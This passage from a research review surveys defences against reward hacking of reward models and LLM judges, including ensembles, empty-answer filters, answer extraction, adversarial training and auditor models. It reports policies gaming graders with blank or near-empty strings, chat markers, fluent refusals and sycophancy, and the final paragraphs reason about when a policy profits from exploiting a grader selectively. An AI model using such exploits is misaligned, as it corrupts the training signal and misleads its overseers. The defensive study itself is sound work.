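An older idea is to combine several reward models, so that a reply has to fool more than one of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a small language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, for example, the smallest ones averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. They disagreed even more about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them. The models had all learned from the same comparisons, so where they disagreed, those comparisons hadn't determined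 the score.

An ensemble lowers the reward for outputs on which its models disagree. In one method, Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. If five models score an output at 3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the reward is −1.8. But if all five score a worthless output at 3, the standard deviation is zero and the reward is 3.

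Taking the median or minimum of several models' scores is only meaningful if the scores share a zero point. One model might score two replies at 5 and 4 while another scores them at −1 and −2, though both predict the same preference. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Ensembles did better than single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when factual accuracy was rewarded and too wordy when quality was, and assistants overused set formats. Most of these are soft biases, although the very short "accurate" summaries are close to the near-empty ones that Pang and colleagues found a year earlier.

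Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several approaches, including one model with several output layers, sets of LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of separately trained reward models. According to the studies it cites, adapters work better than extra output layers. However, the members usually share a pretrained model, an arrangement that Eisenstein and colleagues found less robust. Bukharin and colleagues found that training was more stable with their retrained reward model than with two kinds of ensemble.

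According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), disagreement between judges reveals only the part of an error that is specific to one judge, not the part that all judges share. The paper also cites concurrent work showing that correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three judges each accept an empty response on half of the questions, and one judge's verdict doesn't help predict either of the others'. All three could accept it on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

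How much an ensemble helps against hard exploits therefore depends on whether the exploits transfer between models. It should stop the replies that fooled one Nemotron reward model but failed on the other. It would do much less against a blank space, which Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B each accepted on at least 88% of GSM8K questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Even if a reward required all three to accept, a blank space would earn it on at least 65% of the questions, because the three models' rejection rates add up to less than 35%. Adding Master-RM would reduce this to zero, but so would using Master-RM alone.

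### Cheap checks and what they miss

The simplest defence is a program that gives zero reward to an empty response. In Li and colleagues' 20 runs against the original Qwen3-30B, this would have caught 88% of the false positives. It would have missed the outputs that repeated "AuthProvider" or "You are a helpful assistant". A policy that can't earn reward for writing nothing might instead discover "Okay" and a comma, which fooled the same judge on most maths questions.

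Requiring at least one letter or digit would stop lone symbols too. But it would reject the right answer to a question about which sign belongs between 3 and 5, and it would still let reasoning openers pass.

Another option is to clean the text before the judge reads it. Li and colleagues removed chat markers from their strings, standardised the spacing, and tested them on Qwen3-30B again. At least one string worked on 97% of questions, compared with 96% before cleaning. Cleaning should help more with Omni-Judge, since most of the strings that fool it are chat markers.

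Extracting the final answer before judging is more promising, especially if a separate program does it instead of the judge. Omni-Judge extracts the answer itself and still accepted the ten keys 14.3% of the time on average. A separate program, unlike a judge, can't supply a missing answer. It could look for a box or a line that begins "Final answer:" and give zero reward if it finds neither. That would stop all ten keys, as well as the unfinished solutions for which General-Verifier invented answers.

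Even so, a program like this can't check whether the box contains a real answer. Huang and colleagues' policy learned to answer with "{", and a judge that accepts this symbol would presumably accept it in a box too. The program would also reject correct solutions with unusual formatting, a problem that developers use judges to avoid. Li and colleagues did not test a required answer field, so its effect on their exploits is unknown.

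None of these checks helps much with essays or advice, where there is no short answer to extract. The filters would also pass the fluent refusals that Liu and colleagues' policy learned to write. Hiding the question from the judge worked well in maths, but the judge can't assess an essay or advice without seeing the user's request.

### New attacks on hardened graders

To test hardened judges on new strings, Li and colleagues repeated their search on two of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with a different random seed for shuffling the questions. They found 3,954 strings that the first search hadn't found on those models. For 10.3% of questions, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.4% in the earlier test. For Omni-Judge with balanced training, the rate rose only from 10.0% to 12.3%. Part of the increase for Qwen3-30B may come from the larger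 number of strings, since each one is another chance to fool the judge.

They also ran the search on the hardened judges, and none of its 50 candidates for Omni-Judge or 807 for Qwen3-30B worked. But strings from other models still fooled the same two judges on more than 10% of questions. The search follows a judge's predictions about what comes next, and a policy in training may write something very different from what the judge predicts.

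Reward models show the same gap between attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models and search-ranking models against one kind of attack and tested them on others. Some attacks changed characters or swapped words in a bad response until it outscored a good one. Another kind inserted an unrelated sentence. Their main training method makes an altered copy y′ of each response y and adds a penalty if the copy scores higher:

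penalty = w × max(0, s(y′) − s(y))²

Here s is the score and w sets the strength of the penalty. If an alteration raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty.

Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. For example, resistance to word swaps didn't carry over well to inserted sentences. Combining several kinds of training worked better, and sometimes protected against a given attack better than training on that attack alone. Tamber and colleagues also report that policies showed less reward hacking when trained with reward models that had received the combined training. This fits the Omni-Judge result, where variety mattered more than the number of examples. Tamber and colleagues warn that a weak search for attacks can make a model look robust. Their search ran for up to 512 steps and scored up to 256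 candidates at each step.

Two other methods from 2026 work with a reward model's internal representations instead of its training examples. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its final hidden state, a list of numbers, by a fixed list of weights and adding up the results. *HARVE* (2026) finds the directions in which the hidden states of good answers differ from those of answers that exploit the reward model, and removes those directions from the weights. If the weights are (3, 4) and the exploit changes only the first number in the hidden state, the edited weights are (0, 4), and the exploit no longer affects the score. The method needs no retraining, and the paper reports better robustness on eight reward models with little loss of general ability. But the method can remove only the directions that its examples reveal, and it also removes any real information about quality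 in those directions.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations. They report that an auditor trained on one type of task helps suppress exploits on others. If this holds up, detecting exploits may generalise better than learning to reject particular strings, although their examples, such as sycophancy and gaming code tasks, are quite different from an answer that is only a colon.

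No defence of this kind can show that a grader has no exploits left, because nobody can test every possible text. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds, but a year later Zhang and colleagues showed how to search text far outside normal language, which an attacker that writes fluently rarely produces.

A grader with exploits may still be safe to use in training, however, because a policy gains nothing by always using an exploit that works less often than its honest attempts. On GSM8K, the new strings together fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B on 19% of questions, so no single string worked on more than 19%. A policy that solves half of the questions would lose reward by always writing one of these strings. Li and colleagues' small policy got only 12.8% of its GSM8K outputs right, so it might still have gained from a string that worked nearly 19% of the time. Even a strong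 policy could gain by using an exploit only on questions it can't answer.
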